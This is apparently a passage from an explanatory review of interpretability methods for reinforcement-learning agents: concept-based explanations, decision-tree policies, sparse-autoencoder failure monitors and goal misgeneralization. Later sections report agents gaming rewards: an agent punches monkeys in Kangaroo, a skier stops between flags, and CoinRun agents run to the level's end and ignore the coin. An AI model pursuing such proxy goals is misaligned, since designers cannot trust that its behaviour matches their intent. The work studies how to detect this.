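In the 50-person study by Vamshi and Yang described earlier, prototypes also made people more cautious about scenes where the car failed, but this may be only because those scenes looked unfamiliar. They all came from a modified game with new road types and red obstacles, so people could have predicted trouble by noticing that a scene looked nothing like the example pictures, without understanding how the car chooses its actions. The control group had no pictures to compare the scenes with. Adding a third group that saw random screenshots from ordinary driving would show whether the prototypes themselves made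 the difference.

CW-Net's named concepts also helped safety drivers predict a real car's behavior more accurately on a private track, according to MIT News. The Rundown AI's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* describes two further studies. One involved nine experts from the self-driving company Motional and 30 nonexperts. The other compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering among 99 people, who made better predictions with the concepts, even during surprising events. A person was driving the car in that study's recorded scenes, so the study did not test whether the explanations prevent crashes.

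A wrong explanation can still improve predictions. A driver could have learned to expect the car to stop whenever CW-Net's mistaken score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose, without knowing the real reason it stopped.

### Fewer features, but not fewer missed errors

The largest test of whether fewer features help people comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its estimates. All versions gave the same estimates for ordinary apartments, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

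People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's estimates best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even people who saw no formula. This supports keeping a policy small if people will see it.

But understanding the model did not help people use it. Its estimates were more accurate on average than people's own, so people would have made better estimates by following it closely. Those who saw the two-feature formula followed it no more closely than those who saw only the output of the eight-feature model.

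People who saw the formula also corrected a large error less than people who didn't. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the third experiment, people gave their own estimates before they learned about the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual layout nearly eliminated the difference between the groups. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people so much to take in that they overlooked the layout.

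If the same applies to policies, a display that shows only the inputs behind an action could distract people from the fact that makes the action wrong. It may help to ask people what they would do before showing them the agent's reason, and to flag states that were rare in training.

### One short reason for every step

A person who checks an agent step by step faces far more decisions than the 12 apartments in these tests. In Pong, a point takes about 60 steps and the first player to reach 21 points wins, so a game that ends 21–20 has about 2,460 steps. Reading one short reason for each step, at ten seconds per step, would take almost seven hours.

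Reading a sample of steps is enough to find a wrong reason that the agent uses often. If the agent uses it in half of all steps, ten random steps will almost certainly include an example. Rare wrong reasons also matter, because one bad decision can be enough to crash a car, but they are harder to find. A random sample of 100 steps has only a 12% chance of including a reason that the agent uses in just three of the 2,460 steps.

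Grouping similar steps, as ASAP does, leaves less to read but can hide a rare reason inside a large group. Reading the policy itself avoids this problem. A tree with eight leaves has eight rules however long the game lasts, so a person can check all of them, including those the agent has not yet used.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The Pong agents described by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, scored well by relying on the wrong object. The researchers found this with an agent called SCoBot, which chooses its actions in stages that a person can inspect:

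1. A program lists the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position and color. In the experiments, it read them from the game's memory.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
3. A decision tree chooses the action from these relations. To obtain the tree, the researchers train a small neural network with PPO and distill it with VIPER.

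The relations matter because the tree tests one input at a time. A tree can check whether the ball is above the paddle with one test if the difference between their positions is an input, but it needs many tests if it has only the two separate positions. Removing the relations made the trees worse in six of nine Atari games, but significantly affected the neural version in only one.

The Pong tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position, although one would expect a policy to compare its own paddle with the ball. The opponent's paddle can substitute for the ball because the game moves it to follow the ball with a short delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

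Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent's paddle but let it keep playing, so the ball moved as before. The scores of both SCoBots and ordinary deep agents fell to about the level of random play. The deep agents' failure could be partly due to the unfamiliar sight of a screen without an opponent, so the researchers also used a version where the opponent stays visible but stops moving after returning the ball. They count both tests as evidence against the usual explanations of deep agents.

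The deep agents were using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, but their importance maps couldn't show this. The maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, which wasn't necessarily wrong and looks sensible for a player that wants to hit the ball past its opponent. The tree revealed the problem because the relation the agent used appeared explicitly in it.

Removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining fixed the problem. The new agents could play with the opponent visible or hidden, and their average score in the ordinary game was 17.5 out of 21, compared with 17.2 before. They won with nearly vertical shots that the opponent struggled to reach. An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also worked, even with the opponent still in the list, and it cut the number of steps agents needed to win a first point from 2,230 to about 820.

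This kind of inspection depends on someone choosing useful objects and relations in advance. A list of objects does not describe the corridors of Ms. Pacman, for example. However, when the program missed 5% of objects and misplaced the others by a few pixels, the neural version of SCoBot still learned about as well as it did without these errors in every game except Kangaroo.

A tree for tracking wildfires, from Silva and colleagues, shows a similar weakness. It controls drones that should stay close to two fires, but it never moves them south or east. In the simulator, the fires always spread from southeast to northwest. The tree earned −36 on average, much better than the neural network's −87, so the problem did not show in its return. Anyone who reads the tree can see that the drones could not follow a fire spreading southeast.

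### Sparse features inside an unrestricted policy

A sparse autoencoder looks for something readable inside a policy that nobody has restricted. It takes the list of numbers x that one layer of the policy produces and computes

f = max(0, Wx + b),

where f has several times as many entries as x. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and each feature has a direction uᵢ. Training adjusts the features so that a sum of these directions, weighted by their strengths, rebuilds x as x̂. In its basic form, it minimizes

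‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The second term is an L1 penalty, so only a few features are active at a time. The policy doesn't change, so its return stays the same.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, applied this to three vision-language-action models. They named a feature, for example "gripper closing next", if that description was true almost every time the feature was active. They accepted the name only if it was still true at least 90% of the time in new episodes. Earlier work on such models had found that most features responded only to particular episodes or scenes.

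Ahmed and colleagues then tested some of the names by holding a feature at a high value while a simulated robot moved. In the model OpenVLA, this made the arm move in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion features, raising the share of steps in that direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, the arm moved along the right axis but in the opposite direction. Holding the feature for movement towards +x lowered the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. They attribute this to how π0.5 encodes its decisions, not to a wrong name. But they also say the test confirms a feature's name when the action changes in the way its name describes, and the +x name does not meet that standard.

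The features detected failures well. One monitor computed a linear score from how long each named feature had been active and how often it switched on and off, and raised an alarm when an episode looked abnormal. For π0.5 in simulation, it caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful episodes. A monitor that used all the layer's activations caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%.

Explaining failures worked much less well. Because the score is a sum, the researchers could see which concepts had raised it, and a language model used these to write a short diagnosis. For OpenVLA, the diagnosis gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, it was right in three of eight cases. The model mostly mistook a failure to pick up the lid for a failure to place it, because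 features for holding the lid were briefly active even when the robot never held it.

Some diagnoses also depend on a feature being inactive. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the diagnosis is that the robot decided to close its gripper too early. The 90% rule makes an active feature trustworthy, but "gripper near the bowl" could be inactive because it often fails to activate when the gripper is near the bowl.

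Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to an agent trained partly by reinforcement learning in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*. The agent sorts shapes into four buckets under one of two hidden rules, and learns only whether the game accepts each move. It tries one rule first and switches if the game rejects the move. One feature was active when the agent began an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, a guess that was right about half the time. Each bucket also had a group of features, and at least one was active whenever the agent chose that bucket. But when any feature in a group was active, the agent chose the matching bucket only 51% of the time on average. The researchers did not test whether changing the features would change the agent's moves.

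Sparse features can suggest what a large policy has detected in an image, but they don't rule out any part of the image as an influence on the policy. Each feature can depend on every pixel, and the policy also uses information that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

### The goal behind the inputs

A policy that reads only its own paddle and the ball could have learned to hit the ball or to avoid it. Both behaviors use the same two inputs, so a reader cannot tell which one the policy learned from even a perfectly faithful mask.

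Researchers have often inferred an agent's goals from what it appears to look at. In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues published saliency maps of an agent playing Breakout, a game in which good players tunnel through a wall of bricks to send the ball behind it. The maps became brighter around the tunnel as it opened, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for it. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel in 2020, the bright area did not reliably move with it.

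In another analysis from 2020, Hilton and colleagues studied an agent that played CoinRun, the platform game with a coin at the far right. They found features inside the network that responded to coins, enemies and obstacles. When they edited the network to make the agent blind to particular hazards, it failed more often because of those hazards. This was strong evidence that the agent used those features to avoid danger.

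Hilton and colleagues' analysis did not establish that the goal of the agent they examined was the coin. Delfosse and colleagues recount that later researchers trained other agents with the coin always at the end of the level, then moved it. These agents ignored the coin and ran to the end. This shows that an agent can learn to run to the right instead of to the coin, because both earn the same reward in training.

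Sometimes the agent's goal matches the reward, but the reward does not match what the designer wanted. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor to rescue her child, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. An agent that watches the monkeys closely is using the right inputs for the reward it receives. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues first gave an agent an extra reward based on its distance from the next two flags, so that it would ski between them. It learned to stop between the flags and stay there. A list of its inputs would not have revealed the problem, since a good skier also needs to know where the flags are. Adding a reward for speed got it moving again.

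Someone who can read the whole policy can sometimes predict how the agent will behave in a new situation without running an experiment. In CoinRun, a short tree that moves right only when the coin is to the right will turn back for a coin it has passed, while a tree that moves right regardless of where the coin is will not. A person can work this out from the tree, but someone who has only a mask showing which inputs the policy uses needs to move the coin and watch the agent.
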